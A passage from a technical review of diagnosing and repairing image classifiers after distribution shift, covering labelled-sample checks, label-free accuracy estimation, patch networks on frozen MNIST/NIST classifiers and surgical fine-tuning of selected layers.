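or roughly 50% to 70%. That is plenty to show that a classifier which used to score 99% is in trouble. Halving the margin takes 400 labels. Small losses are harder to rule out: even if all 100 answers are right, the true error rate could still be nearly 3%.

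The same 100 labels also fill in a confusion matrix, a table with a row for each true label and a column for each prediction. If the labels 2 and 4 have been swapped, nearly all the 2s land in column 4 and nearly all the 4s in column 2. Blur usually spreads the errors among digits with similar shapes. If the digits 5–9 are new, their rows have entries but their columns stay empty. A change in class frequencies alters the row totals but not the pattern within each row. Upside-down digits can be mistaken for a label swap because 6s land in column 9 and 9s in column 6, so it's worth looking at a few of the images too.

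Each row has only about ten images. If all ten 2s are read as 4s, that is unlikely to be chance, but six right out of ten is consistent with an accuracy anywhere from about 31% to 83%. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) studies the related problem of estimating how a classifier's scores are distributed within each class. For that problem, the number of labels needed grows in proportion to K log K / ε² for K classes and precision ε. With the same scaling and precision, going from ten digits to NIST's 36 characters would need between five and six times as many labels.

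Rabanser and colleagues suggest a different sample for judging whether a shift is harmful. They train a network to separate source from target images, then label the ones it most confidently assigns to the target. This finds damage quickly when only some of the images have changed. But these are the most unusual images, so accuracy on them may be well below accuracy on the whole stream. It also doesn't help with swapped labels, because the network has no difference to learn.

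When labels are scarce, prediction-powered inference can tighten an estimate by combining the labelled examples with predictions on many unlabelled ones. *Generalized Prediction-Powered Inference, with Application to Binary Classifier Evaluation* (2026) warns that a difference in p(x) between the labelled and unlabelled examples needs separate treatment. Combining last month's labelled images with today's unlabelled ones could easily introduce such a difference.

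### Estimating accuracy without labels

When there are no labels for the target images, the classifier's confidence can be used to estimate its accuracy. In *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) set a confidence threshold so that the share of labelled source images below it equals the classifier's error rate on those images. If the classifier gets 1% of source images wrong, 1% of them fall below the threshold. If 12% of target images fall below the same threshold, the estimated accuracy on target images is 88%. In their tests, these estimates were two to four times as accurate as those from earlier methods.

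They also prove that no such method can work for every kind of shift. The sloppy stroke that could be a 1 or a 7 shows why. Suppose 80% of 1s and 80% of 7s are clear, and the rest are this ambiguous stroke, which the classifier always reads as a 7. When both digits are equally common, it gets 10% of the images wrong. Now suppose the target data has 72% clear 1s, 8% clear 7s and 20% ambiguous strokes. Two different shifts could produce this same set of images. If 1s have become nine times as common as 7s, then 90% of the ambiguous strokes are 1s and the error rate is 18%. If instead p(y | x) is unchanged, half of them are still 7s and the error rate stays at 10%.

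This also limits the identification procedure of Roschewitz and colleagues, which would attribute both cases to a change in class frequencies. *Importance Weighting for Unlabeled-unlabeled Learning under Distribution Shift* (2026) makes the broader claim that shift types are "generally difficult or impossible to identify from unlabeled data". The medical results are still credible, because a new scanner changes images in ways that no new mixture of the old images would reproduce.

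More recent methods still rely on assumptions. In *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) rescale CLIP's confidence to match the base classifier's, blend the two models' predictions, and estimate accuracy from how well the base classifier agrees with the blend. They assume covariate shift and an unchanged list of classes. Across 18 test sets, including MNIST ones, their estimates were off by an average of 6.53 percentage points, against 6.72 for the next-best method. By the usual sampling formula, labelling about 40 randomly chosen images would be as accurate, and it would also work if the labels had been swapped.

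Confidence is especially misleading when images show unfamiliar subtypes of familiar classes. In *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy*, Su, Julbe i Juanola and Hu (2026) trained networks on broad categories and tested them on subtypes missing from training, such as ships for a network that had learned "vehicle" from cars and planes. On one set of animal photographs, a residual network's accuracy fell from 89.2% to 56.8%, while its average confidence fell only from 93.4% to 84.4%. When they corrupted familiar images enough to cause the same loss of accuracy, confidence fell by 19 points, which is a clearer signal but still well short of the actual loss.

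An owner may only need to know whether accuracy has dropped too far. Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, give the network a last layer from which they can sample many slightly different versions. Their method raises an alarm when at least one version disagrees with the main prediction on more images than is normal for source data. With 50 images from CIFAR-10.1, a newly collected counterpart to CIFAR-10, it detected the loss of accuracy 74% of the time, while a test on the classifier's outputs did so 12% of the time. An older method, Detectron, reached 83%, but it needs the source data and further training during monitoring. Nguyen and colleagues report that their results vary considerably between runs.

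The test in *Suitability Filter* (Pouget, Yaghini and colleagues, 2025) starts by assuming that accuracy has fallen by more than an allowed margin. It returns "suitable" only when the evidence is strong enough to reject that assumption, and "inconclusive" otherwise. On a benchmark of satellite images, it detected every drop of more than three percentage points. But it relies on estimates of the classifier's probability of being correct, and these must hold on the target data. Pouget and colleagues consider this impossible to ensure without assumptions about the shift.

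### From symptom to repair

When two changes occur together, the order of repairs can matter. Methods that correct class frequencies assume that nothing else has changed, and Roschewitz and colleagues warn that using them on an appearance shift can badly distort a model's probabilities. It is therefore safer to deal with the dirty scanner first and then estimate the frequencies again. The table lists a suggested first repair for each case.

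| Unlabelled images | Labelled sample | Likely change | Candidate repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features differ | Accuracy as before | Harmless shift | Leave the model alone and keep checking |
| Features differ, and images look noisy or blurred | Errors mostly between similar shapes | Appearance shift | Fix the camera or clean the input; otherwise recompute normalisation statistics or retrain early layers |
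| Features differ, and images look turned | Many classes fail, and 6 and 9 change places | Orientation shift | Turn the images back, or train a patch network |
| Difference disappears after resampling the classes | Row totals change, but the pattern within rows doesn't | Class-frequency shift | Adjust the output probabilities |
| No difference | Whole classes move to another column | Label remapping | Reassign the outputs or retrain the last layer |
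| Features differ, with unfamiliar objects | Some true labels never appear among the predictions | New classes | Add outputs or a patch network |
| Difference remains after resampling | Row totals change, and errors rise within rows | Appearance and class-frequency shift | Repair the appearance, then re-estimate the frequencies |
| Features differ, and images look noisy | Whole classes move, with other errors scattered around them | Appearance shift and label remapping | Use labels to reassign the outputs, and treat the appearance separately |

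## Adding a patch network to a frozen classifier

A patch network is one candidate repair when digits appear upside down or new classes are introduced. The most detailed study of patch networks is still the 2019 report by Kauschke and Lehmann. The patch takes activations from inside the frozen base classifier as input, so it can use features that took many images to learn.

### Three steps

The neural version follows the same steps as the 2018 method of Kauschke and Fürnkranz, which trains an error estimator on the base classifier's mistakes, trains a patch, and uses the estimator to choose which images go to the patch. In the neural version, the estimator and the patch both take the activations of one inner layer of the base classifier, called the engagement layer, as input. They have the same hidden layer, but the estimator has only two outputs. Both continue training on each later batch,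 whereas the 2018 method stored several past batches and trained on all of them.

A simpler version, called "patch alone" below, has no estimator, and the patch classifies every image after the change. It was the best version in many of the tests. The word "patch" is somewhat loose here, because the result is a new classifier built on the old network's features.

### Choosing the engagement layer

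To find out where a patch should attach, Kauschke and Lehmann connected one with 128 hidden units to each layer in turn and let it answer every image. The best layer depended mainly on the architecture:

| Base classifier | Layers to try | What happens elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | First or second hidden layer | Accuracy falls gradually in later layers |
| Convolutional | Last convolutional or last pooling layer | Accuracy drops sharply at the fully connected layers near the output |
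| Residual | Output of the last residual block, or the last pooling layer | Patches on the early blocks do about as well as if they read noise |

Their explanation is that a layer can be too general or too specific. With very early activations, the patch has to learn most of the features itself. Late activations keep the features that separated the old classes but lose details that the new task may need. Fully connected layers seem to become specific quickly, while convolutional layers stay useful for longer.

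A harder change also favours an earlier layer, at least in the fully connected network. On NIST, its second hidden layer was best for the flip, rotate and appear streams. The first hidden layer was best for remap and transfer, where a network that had seen only digits had to handle letters.

An owner can try both candidate layers. In 24 of the 30 combinations of stream and architecture, the earlier layer gave better final accuracy, but the later one recovered faster in 17. If labels will keep arriving for a long time, the earlier layer is probably the better choice.

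The result for early residual blocks is odd, because every later layer gets its information from them. The small patch may have failed to train on those activations. Results also depended heavily on how a layer's output was processed before the patch read it. On NIST-flip, a patch that read the raw output of the residual network's first convolutional layer averaged 49%. It averaged 22% after normalisation and 9% after ReLU, the step that sets negative values to zero. But the best engagement layer in each network worked best with ReLU applied.

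More recent work also suggests trying earlier layers in residual networks. Uselis and Oh (2025), in *Intermediate Layer Classifiers for OOD generalization*, trained linear classifiers on the layers of frozen, publicly available models, using plenty of labelled target images. In residual networks, classifiers on the best inner layer beat those on the layer just before the output by 16.8 percentage points on Colored MNIST and by 6.3 on CIFAR-10-C. The last pooling layer, one of the two candidates in the table, is the layer just before the output, so it may often be too late in the network for the patch.

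In vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of small tiles, the gains on the same two tests were only 1.1 and 1.3 points. On CIFAR-100-C, a set of corrupted images with 100 classes, the inner layers were slightly worse. *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (2026) found that in a mid-sized vision transformer, the last layer held up well on ordinary photographs, and inner layers became more useful as the shift grew.

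Uselis and Oh used labelled target images to pick the best layer, and an owner would also have to set some aside for this. Rules about depth can fail on a new architecture. For example, *Losing the name before the box* (2026) measured how much old ability object detectors lost when training reached different depths, and in three of seven comparisons, reaching the deepest stage did not cause the greatest loss.

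### One hidden layer is enough

Kauschke and Lehmann then compared 25 patch designs with one to three hidden layers, running each five times. Here are some of the results for NIST-flip, with patches attached to the last convolutional layer:

| Hidden layers | Average accuracy | Final accuracy | Recovery time (batches) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 88.5% | 93.6% | 10.2 |
| 512 | 89.3% | 93.9% | 9.4 |
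| 2,048 | 89.3% | 93.8% | 8.4 |
| 1,024 and 512 | 87.0% | 93.4% | 13.4 |
| 2,048, 512 and 128 | 82.5% | 92.4% | 17.4 |

The deeper patches nearly catch up by the end, so their main weakness is slow learning. Across all streams and architectures, single layers of 512, 1,024, 1,536 and 2,048 units took the top four places on every measure. The differences between those four sizes are tiny, and going from 512 to 2,048 units mostly increases memory use.

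The main comparison used 512 units with dropout, which switches off random activations during training to reduce overfitting. Here it switched off a quarter of the inputs and half of the hidden units. On convolutional networks, dropout raised average accuracy from 87.0% to 87.4%, so it helps a little, but the repair does not depend on it.

### Which images should train the patch

If the patch will answer only when the base classifier is wrong, it might as well specialise. Kauschke and Lehmann compared three training schemes:

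- **Inclusive:** the patch trains on every image in the new batch.
- **Exclusive:** it trains only on images that the base classifier got wrong.
- **Semi-exclusive:** it trains on the base classifier's errors and on any other images that the estimator flags as errors.

With perfect routing, the exclusive patch usually gives the highest combined accuracy. Perfect routing means that an image counts as correct if either the base classifier or the patch gets it right, which no real estimator can guarantee. On NIST-appear, the base classifier averaged 95.7% with the exclusive patch and 92.4% with the inclusive patch. The advantage was smaller where the base classifier made more errors, as on MNIST-flip (94.6% against 94.0%). When the base classifier gets everything wrong, the two schemes train on the same images.

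Real estimators make mistakes, which harm an exclusive patch the most. Suppose the labels 2 and 4 are swapped, as are 3 and 5. The base classifier still classifies 7s correctly, so the exclusive patch trains on very few of them and will probably misclassify any 7 the estimator sends it. An inclusive patch trains on many 7s, so it can handle those routed to it by mistake.

In a version of NIST-appear where the base classifier started with only the letters I to Z, the exclusive patch with a real estimator averaged 84.9%. The inclusive and semi-exclusive patches both averaged 87.7%, but the patch alone reached 89.1%. Semi-exclusive training therefore makes up most of the exclusive patch's shortfall but has no clear advantage over training on everything. Inclusive training is simpler and seems the sensible default.

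### When routing beats the patch alone

How good does an estimator have to be? Let b be the base classifier's accuracy on target images, a the patch's accuracy and e the estimator's. Assume that their errors are independent and that the estimator is equally accurate whether the base classifier is right or wrong. There are two cases:

- The base classifier is right, with probability b. The answer is correct if the estimator keeps it (probability e), or sends the image to the patch and the patch is right (probability (1 − e) a).
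- The base classifier is wrong, with probability 1 − b. The answer is correct only if the estimator notices and the patch is right (probability e a).

Adding them up gives

accuracy with routing = b [e + (1 − e) a] + (1 − b) e a

The patch alone scores a. Routing therefore wins when

b > a (1 − e) / [a (1 − e) + e (1 − a)]

If the patch is right 95% of the time and the estimator is right 90% of the time, the threshold is 0.095 / (0.095 + 0.045), or about 68%, which is hard for a classifier in need of repair to meet.

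An example with 1,000 images shows why. Suppose the base classifier is right on 600 of them. The estimator keeps 540 of those answers, including 27 that the patch would have got wrong. Of the 400 images that the base classifier gets wrong, the estimator mistakenly keeps its answers on 40, and the patch would have got 38 of those right. Routing therefore gains 27 correct answers and loses 38, so accuracy falls from 95% with the patch alone to 93.9%.

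Compared with using the patch on every image, keeping a wrong answer from the base classifier lowers accuracy, while sending an image to the patch unnecessarily does not. Once the patch is good, the system should therefore use the patch by default and keep the base classifier's answer only when the estimator gives very high confidence that it is correct. The three-step procedure instead uses the patch only when the estimator gives high confidence that the base classifier is wrong.

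The threshold changes as the patch learns:

| Patch accuracy | Estimator accuracy | Base accuracy above which routing wins |
|---|---|---|
| 61.5% | 85% | 22% |
| 95% | 90% | 68% |
| 95% | 95% | 50% |
| 98% | 90% | 84% |
| 98% | 95% | 72% |

The first row is close to what Kauschke and Lehmann saw in one run on 36 classes. After one batch, the patch was 61.5% accurate and the estimator over 85%. The estimator's task is easier at first because it chooses between only two answers and can do well by always giving the more common one. By the end of the stream, the estimator was about as accurate as the patch or slightly worse. Routing is therefore most useful just after a change and harder to justify later.

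In their experiments with convolutional networks, the patch alone generally had the best average and final accuracy when the base classifier was right on about 65% of the target images or fewer. This observed threshold is close to the calculated 68%, but the match depends on the accuracies put into the formula, and the threshold differed between the two measures. On the NIST streams, routing with an inclusive patch had lower average accuracy than the patch alone when the base classifier's accuracy was 64.5%, and higher when it was 69.9%. In final accuracy, routing was still slightly behind when the base classifier's accuracy was 80.5%, and ahead at 85.4%. The formula predicts a higher threshold at the end of the stream because the patch has improved while the base classifier has stayed the same.

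Routing can make recovery much faster when the base classifier is strong. In the MNIST-appear variant where only the 9s are new, the base classifier still labels 88.8% of images correctly after the change. With an inclusive patch, routing recovered in 1.2 batches, while the patch alone took 6.1.

The independence assumption is doubtful, since the estimator and the patch use the same activations and probably make errors on the same images. This could raise or lower the threshold. If the estimator mostly misses errors that the patch couldn't have corrected, those misses have little effect on accuracy. But it may also fail to keep the base classifier's correct answers on images that the patch gets wrong, which would reduce the gain from routing.

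An estimator can also predict the patch's errors instead of the base classifier's. The system then uses the patch's output unless the estimator predicts that it is wrong. Under the same assumptions, both designs have the same accuracy formula, so any difference between them must come from how accurate their estimators are. The patch's errors were often easier to predict. On MNIST-remap with the convolutional network, this design averaged 94.9%, compared with 88.4% for estimating the base classifier's errors. It is also safer when the patch is good, because if the estimator always predicts success, the system still uses the patch's output.

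It does worse when the patch's errors keep changing. On NIST-rotate with the fully connected network, it averaged 33.5%, compared with 38.5% for an estimator of the base classifier's errors. The transfer streams are another exception, because the base classifier is always wrong there and an estimator of its errors quickly learns to send everything to the patch.

### Patching against retraining the old weights

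Kauschke and Lehmann compared seven versions of patching with two ways of retraining the old network. Last-layers retraining freezes everything up to and including the engagement layer and continues training the rest. Full updating continues training every weight. They ran each method ten times on all ten streams and with all three architectures. In the table, each cell gives average accuracy and then final accuracy:

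| Stream | Fully connected: patch alone | Fully connected: full updating | Residual: patch alone | Residual: full updating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-flip | 90.8% / 93.6% | 85.2% / 94.6% | 95.2% / 97.4% | 94.2% / 98.0% |
| MNIST-rotate | 67.3% / 71.2% | 71.1% / 70.3% | 68.6% / 72.6% | 67.5% / 69.4% |
| MNIST-appear | 88.1% / 95.0% | 79.4% / 95.6% | 91.4% / 97.0% | 92.2% / 98.3% |
| MNIST-remap | 92.0% / 95.4% | 89.7% / 95.4% | 92.4% / 97.4% | 92.8% / 98.9% |
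| MNIST-transfer | 91.8% / 95.4% | 67.4% / 93.7% | 92.0% / 97.4% | 91.8% / 98.0% |

The biggest gap is on MNIST-transfer with the fully connected network, where the patch averaged 91.8% accuracy and full updating 67.4%. By the last five batches, the difference had shrunk to less than two points. The patch's main advantage is speed. It recovered after 5.9 batches, or about 4,100 labelled digits, while full updating needed 28.2 batches, or about 19,700. This would matter a great deal to an owner who pays for every label, but final accuracy matters more if free labels arrive all the time and the classifier will stay in use for years.

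On residual networks, full updating had the highest final accuracy of all the methods on six of the ten streams, while the patch alone had the highest average accuracy on six. On NIST-appear, full updating was best on every measure, including recovery time. Kauschke and Lehmann were surprised that the residual network adapted so quickly, because it had needed more training than the others at the start, and they don't have a firm explanation. Full updating is worth trying for a residual network with plenty of labels, although it takes more computing and overwrites the old classifier.

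Patching did best with convolutional networks. On NIST-flip, the patch alone averaged 90.5% accuracy and finished at 93.8%, while full updating averaged 65.6% and finished at 88.6%. Full updating had slightly higher final accuracy on NIST-appear (95.0% to 94.5%), the stream where the old network still classifies the most images correctly.

### How much came from starting with random weights

The comparison has a complication. Each patch starts from random weights, whereas both kinds of retraining start from the old ones, which produced the wrong answers in the first place. To measure the effect, Kauschke and Lehmann repeated last-layers retraining with those layers reset to random values. The average accuracies for the convolutional networks were:

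| Stream | Patch alone | Last layers, old weights | Last layers, random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-flip | 94.5% | 87.2% | 93.5% |
| MNIST-rotate | 72.8% | 74.6% | 72.5% |
| MNIST-appear | 92.9% | 92.8% | 92.3% |
| MNIST-remap | 94.9% | 91.5% | 94.1% |
| MNIST-transfer | 94.7% | 91.1% | 94.0% |
| NIST-flip | 90.5% | 71.3% | 88.8% |
| NIST-rotate | 59.0% | 52.4% | 54.7% |
| NIST-appear | 91.4% | 91.4% | 91.0% |
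| NIST-remap | 93.7% | 85.9% | 92.2% |
| NIST-transfer | 88.4% | 80.3% | 85.8% |

On the flip, remap and transfer streams, resetting the last layers to random weights before retraining them closes 68% to 91% of the gap to the patch. Most of the patch's advantage on these streams therefore came from its random start. This makes sense because, with a convolutional base, the two repairs are almost the same network. Both put one hidden layer on frozen convolutional features, with 512 units in the patch and 128 or 256 in the old network.

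The effect was even larger with residual bases, where last-layers retraining can change only a single output layer. On NIST-flip, this retraining averaged 49.4% with old weights and 86.0% with random ones.

With fully connected bases, by contrast, last-layers retraining worked better from old weights than from random ones on every stream except the two transfer streams, but the patch was still clearly more accurate on most of them. On MNIST-flip, last-layers retraining averaged 83.9% with old weights and 82.4% with random ones, while the patch averaged 90.8%. The likely reason is that last-layers retraining has to adjust four hidden layers and the output layer in this network, and the patch experiments had already shown that deep additions learn slowly.

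As a rule of thumb, Kauschke and Lehmann suggest keeping the old weights if the base classifier is right on more than about 50% of target images, and resetting them otherwise. The classifier's owner could also use this rule to prepare a patch in advance. They would train the patch on source images, then measure the base classifier's accuracy on the first labelled batch after the change. If accuracy is below 50%, they would restart the patch from random weights.

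None of the compared methods resets the last layers and then updates the whole network. A method that did so would be a fairer baseline for the patch, especially on streams where the old output weights hurt performance.

### What a patch costs

A "small" network can be larger than the one it repairs. The MNIST convolutional network shrinks a digit from 28 by 28 pixels to 24 by 24 positions after its two filter layers, assuming the usual default of no padding at the edges. Pooling halves each side, which leaves 12 × 12 × 64 = 9,216 activations. A patch that reads them has

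9,216 × 512 + 512 + 512 × 10 + 10 ≈ 4.7 million weights

The whole base classifier has about 1.2 million trainable weights, because its hidden layer has only 128 units. Kauschke and Lehmann describe full updating as the method with the most trainable weights, but on this network the patch has almost four times as many. An error estimator adds another 4.7 million.

The same calculation gives very different results for the other MNIST networks. The fully connected network has about 5.3 million weights and its patch has 1.1 million. The residual network has roughly 7 million and its patch roughly 2 million. The size of the patch depends on the number of activations in the engagement layer, since each one connects to every hidden unit.

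Two easy ways to reduce the patch's weights are to connect it to the last pooling layer instead of the convolutional layer before it, which cuts them to about a quarter, and to use fewer hidden units. The initialisation experiment gives a rough estimate of how much worse a narrower patch performs. On MNIST, retraining the last layers from random weights is the same as training a patch with 128 hidden units, apart from small differences in dropout. This smaller network has about 1.2 million weights and scored on average between 0.3 and 1.0 points lower than the 512-unit patch.

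The patch adds computation as well as memory use. The base classifier needs about 12 million multiplications per digit, most of them in its second filter layer, and the patch adds 4.7 million. Training takes less computation than one might expect from these figures, because the gradients stop at the engagement layer and don't pass through the filters.

### Side networks on larger models

Newer methods apply the same idea to large transformers, where avoiding gradients through the frozen model saves a lot of memory. *Ladder Up, Memory Down* (2025) describes a family of these methods in which layers of a frozen transformer feed layers of a smaller, trainable one. In a full ladder, frozen layer i feeds trainable layer i. In a cascade, only the last frozen layer feeds the first trainable layer. A patch network would have a single connection, from the engagement layer to the patch's first layer.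 A ladder avoids the need to choose one layer, but the added network is larger. The paper also proposes an extended version with extra layers in the trainable network, so that it can do more processing than the frozen model.

With very few labels, it may be better not to train a side network. *LAMP* (2026) corrects the predictions of a frozen CLIP model using activations from several inner layers, without any gradient training. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, it used 16 labelled images per class and beat the published scores of ProKeR, another training-free method, by 0.85 to 1.28 percentage points, depending on the version of CLIP. The corrections fitted on ImageNet also helped on a newly collected set of photographs and on sketches, in all twelve combinations of test set, model and random seed. The gains over ProKeR are small, but they are measured against a model that was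 already adapted, whereas the patches on MNIST started from classifiers that had stopped working.

Added units can also learn a different type of data. In *What Should We Freeze?* (2026), a frozen image network kept its accuracy on images while an "annex" of new units learned to classify point clouds (objects recorded as sets of points in space). This result comes from a single run.

For an ordinary classifier, the main obstacle is likely to be the number of labels needed. On MNIST-remap, the convolutional network with the patch alone took 4.3 batches, or about 3,000 labelled digits, to recover. An owner with only a few dozen labels per class has to adjust far fewer weights or start from weights that are already nearly right.

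## Choosing which layers to retrain with a few labelled images

Surgical fine-tuning suits an owner with few labels because it starts from the old weights and adjusts only one contiguous group of layers. Suppose the mail room's scanner blurs the digits and a clerk has labelled 100 of them. The small convolutional network has about 1.2 million weights, but its first layer has only 320 (nine weights and one offset for each of its 32 filters). Retraining only that layer may undo much of the blur, and adjusting so few weights makes the network much less able to memorise the 100 digits.

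### One group of layers at a time

Let θ_1, …, θ_n be the weights of the network's n layers. Lee and colleagues pick a set S of layers and solve

minimise L(θ_1, …, θ_n) over the θ_i with i in S

where L is the average loss on the labelled target images. All other weights keep their old values. S = {1} retrains the first layer, S = {n} the last, and S = {1, …, n} is ordinary full fine-tuning.

Full fine-tuning can always fit the labelled images at least as well as retraining only some layers, because it can produce every network that partial retraining can. But it can do worse on images outside the sample if most layers already suit the target data, because changing those layers mainly fits accidents of the sample. This argument depends on labels being scarce. In tests on corrupted photographs, the advantage of retraining only the first block shrank as Lee and colleagues added labels. With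 as few as one image per class, retraining the first block alone did at least as well as retraining the whole network.

Their main tests used a 26-layer residual network for CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-Flip (which reverses the order of the ten labels) and a 50-layer one for the other datasets. They divided each network into three or four blocks plus the last layer, retrained each part separately, and used three random seeds for each experiment. The "best part" column gives the accuracy of whichever part did best on held-out target labels.

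| Target data | What changed | No repair | All layers | Best part | Which part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | Noise, blur and other corruptions | 52.6% | 79.9% | 82.8% | First block |
| ImageNet-C | Corruptions | 18.2% | 50.7% | 51.6% | First block |
| Living-17 | New subtypes of 17 animal classes | 80.7% | 92.8% | 93.2% | Middle block |
| Entity-30 | New subtypes of 30 broad classes | 58.6% | 79.3% | 81.2% | Middle block |
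| CIFAR-Flip | Every label | 0% | 85.9% | 93.8% | Last layer |
| Waterbirds | Background no longer goes with the bird | 31.7% | 88.0% | 89.9% | Last layer |
| CelebA | Gender no longer goes with hair colour | 27.8% | 82.2% | 86.2% | Last layer |

Most of the improvement comes from retraining itself rather than from the choice of layers. On CIFAR-10-C, full fine-tuning adds 27 points, and retraining only the best block instead adds another three. The extra gain from choosing a block is within the variation between runs on Living-17, and may be on Waterbirds too. The scores before retraining on Waterbirds and CelebA are below the 50% that guessing would give, so they are probably accuracies on the worst-scoring group of images.

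The largest gain, on CIFAR-Flip, may partly reflect the training settings. Lee and colleagues tried learning rates (the size of each weight adjustment) of up to 0.1 for the last layer but no more than 0.001 for everything else. When every old answer is wrong, the output weights must change a lot, and full fine-tuning might have done as well with a higher learning rate.

In a more controlled experiment, Lee and colleagues damaged the network instead of the data, adding noise to the weights of one block and then retraining different parts. When the first block was damaged, retraining it restored accuracy to 92.5%, compared with 87.8% for retraining all layers and 33.7% for retraining only the last layer. When the last layer was damaged, retraining the block before it worked as well (92.0%) as retraining the last layer itself (91.8%). Choosing the wrong part to retrain near the output may therefore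 reduce accuracy very little, while a fault in the first block is very hard to correct by retraining the last layer.

### Tissue scans and satellite photographs

Lee and colleagues also tested two natural shifts on ViT-B/16, a vision transformer from CLIP. Camelyon17 contains tissue images from several hospitals, whose equipment and processing differ. FMoW contains satellite photographs of 62 kinds of building and land use, with target images from Africa. They repaired the model using only 100 labelled images for Camelyon17 and 62 for FMoW, one for each FMoW class. They first used SGD, a standard optimiser, which turns gradients into weight changes. They later used another optimiser, AdamW, and added a larger transformer, ViT-L/14.

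| Retrained part | Camelyon17, SGD | Camelyon17, AdamW | FMoW, SGD | FMoW, AdamW | FMoW, larger model, AdamW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.2% | 96.2% | 35.5% | 41.7% | 50.3% |
| All layers | 92.3% | 96.4% | 38.9% | 29.2% | 52.9% |
| Embedding | 95.6% | 96.9% | 36.0% | 41.8% | 50.1% |
| First three blocks | 92.5% | 95.0% | 39.8% | 26.7% | 51.6% |
| Last three blocks | 87.5% | 96.6% | 44.9% | 46.1% | 52.4% |
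| Last layer | 90.1% | 96.7% | 36.9% | 42.6% | 52.3% |

The SGD results fit the pattern well. Retraining the embedding, the layer that first turns patches of the image into numbers, worked best for the change of hospital, which mostly affects how the images look. Retraining the last three blocks worked best on FMoW, where buildings differ in shape and spacing from region to region.

The Camelyon17 result is much less impressive with AdamW. Using AdamW for source training as well raised the unrepaired score from 86.2% to 96.2%, a bigger gain than any repair had achieved. Retraining the embedding still worked best, but it beat retraining the last layer by only 0.2 points. On FMoW, retraining the last three blocks was still best in the smaller model, while full fine-tuning lowered accuracy by more than 12 points. In the larger model, full fine-tuning had the highest average, but its lead over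 retraining the last three blocks was smaller than the variation between runs.

The middle-layer result also held for a transformer. On Living-17, retraining the third of four blocks in ViT-B/16 gave 86.1% accuracy, compared with 77.3% for retraining all layers and 72.6% for retraining only the last part.

### Why the right layer can be enough

Two-layer networks show how the location of a change affects the repair. Let

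f(x) = vᵀ φ(B x)

where B holds the first layer's weights, v holds the last layer's, and φ is ReLU. Assume the network fits the source data perfectly.

Suppose the target images are x' = A x for some invertible matrix A, and the labels stay the same. Some kinds of blur and brightness change are close to this. As with Permuted MNIST, retraining the first layer can undo the change, since replacing its weights B with B A⁻¹ gives zero loss. Retraining only the last layer can't always do this. For example, if A turns x into −x and every entry of B x was positive, ReLU now outputs only zeros, so f(x') is zero for any last-layer weights v.

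If the images instead stay the same and every target value is multiplied by t, replacing v with t v gives zero loss. Changing only B may fail. For example, if t is −1 and every entry of v is positive, the network would have to output negative numbers, which it can't do because ReLU's outputs are never negative.

### How full fine-tuning can damage what it never sees

Full fine-tuning could find either solution, so these arguments don't establish that it is worse. To show that it can be worse, Lee and colleagues simplify the network further to f(x) = v (b · x), which has one hidden unit and no ReLU. An example with three inputs illustrates the mechanism.

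The network starts with v = 1 and b = (2, 2, 0), so it computes 2x₁ + 2x₂, which is correct on the source data. In the target data, the correct answer is 2x₁ + 2x₂ + 2x₃. The labelled sample has examples that use x₁ or x₃, but by chance none that use x₂.

First-layer tuning repairs the network perfectly. It raises b₃ from 0 to 2 and leaves b₂ unchanged, because no labelled example involves b₂, so the network still responds to x₂ with the correct factor of 2.

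Full fine-tuning also changes v. Gradient descent with very small steps keeps v² − |b|² constant, here at 1 − 8 = −7. Fitting the sample requires v b₁ = 2 and v b₃ = 2, while b₂ stays at 2. Solving these equations gives v ≈ 1.30 and b₁ = b₃ ≈ 1.53. The network fits every labelled example, but its response to x₂ is 2v ≈ 2.61, which is 30% too high. In the mail room, x₂ might be an unusual way of writing a 4 that doesn't appear among the 100 labelled digits.

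The general theorem makes strong assumptions:

- The network predicts a number, is linear, has one hidden unit in the part about full fine-tuning, and fits the source data perfectly.
- Half of the target inputs look like source inputs. The other half lie in new directions at right angles to all the old ones.
- The correct relation between inputs and outputs is the same for both.
- The sample is large enough to cover the new directions but smaller than the number of source directions. For 95% certainty, the proof asks for about 37 examples per new direction.

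Under these conditions, first-layer tuning very probably reaches zero loss, and full fine-tuning never does, even if training stops early. But the theorem shows only that such cases exist and does not quantify the harm from full fine-tuning. It makes the explanation plausible for deep networks but does not show how often the problem occurs in them.

### Choosing layers by gradient size

Testing every block takes several training runs. Lee and colleagues also tried a shortcut, Auto-RGN, that needs only one. For each set of weights θ with gradient g, it computes the relative gradient norm

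RGN = ‖g‖ / ‖θ‖

Auto-RGN is based on the idea that a large gradient marks weights that the target data would change a lot. Dividing the gradient by the size of the weights makes layers of different scales comparable, as *Adaptive transfer learning for surgical tool presence detection in laparoscopic videos* (2025) explains. At each epoch (a pass through the labelled images), Auto-RGN rescales these ratios to lie between 0 and 1 and multiplies each layer's learning rate by its rescaled ratio, so layers with small ratios barely change.

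Auto-RGN beat full fine-tuning on five of the seven datasets in the first table and tied on Waterbirds and CelebA. Averaged over all seven, it gained only 0.8 points over full fine-tuning, while retraining only the best part of the network gained 2.8. Auto-RGN fell furthest short on CIFAR-Flip, where it reached 87.7% accuracy, compared with 93.8% for retraining only the last layer. Choosing layers by a second criterion, based on how consistent the gradients are across images, gave just 17.3% on the same dataset.

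Later results are mixed. In *Bio-inspired fine-tuning for selective transfer learning in image classification*, Davila, Colan and Hasegawa (2026) retrained a residual network, originally trained on ImageNet, on nine other datasets. Auto-RGN beat full fine-tuning on five and lost to it on four. On photographs of flowers, it lost with this network and with all three other architectures they tried.

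*Critical Damping as a Momentum Schedule* (Pasichnyk, 2026) tested a rule similar to Auto-RGN. The rule computed gradients on the images that a CIFAR-10 network got wrong, then picked the three layer groups, out of seven, with the largest gradients. This choice ranked 11th among the 35 possible combinations. Combinations that included the group with the largest gradient did better on average, and several that included groups with small gradients did harm. However, the rule used plain gradient size, the data had not shifted, and outcomes spanned only about 0.4 points of accuracy, so the experiment provides little evidence of how Auto-RGN would handle a real fault. It does suggest comparing any automatic choice with a few arbitrary ones.

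### Retraining the last layer on balanced data

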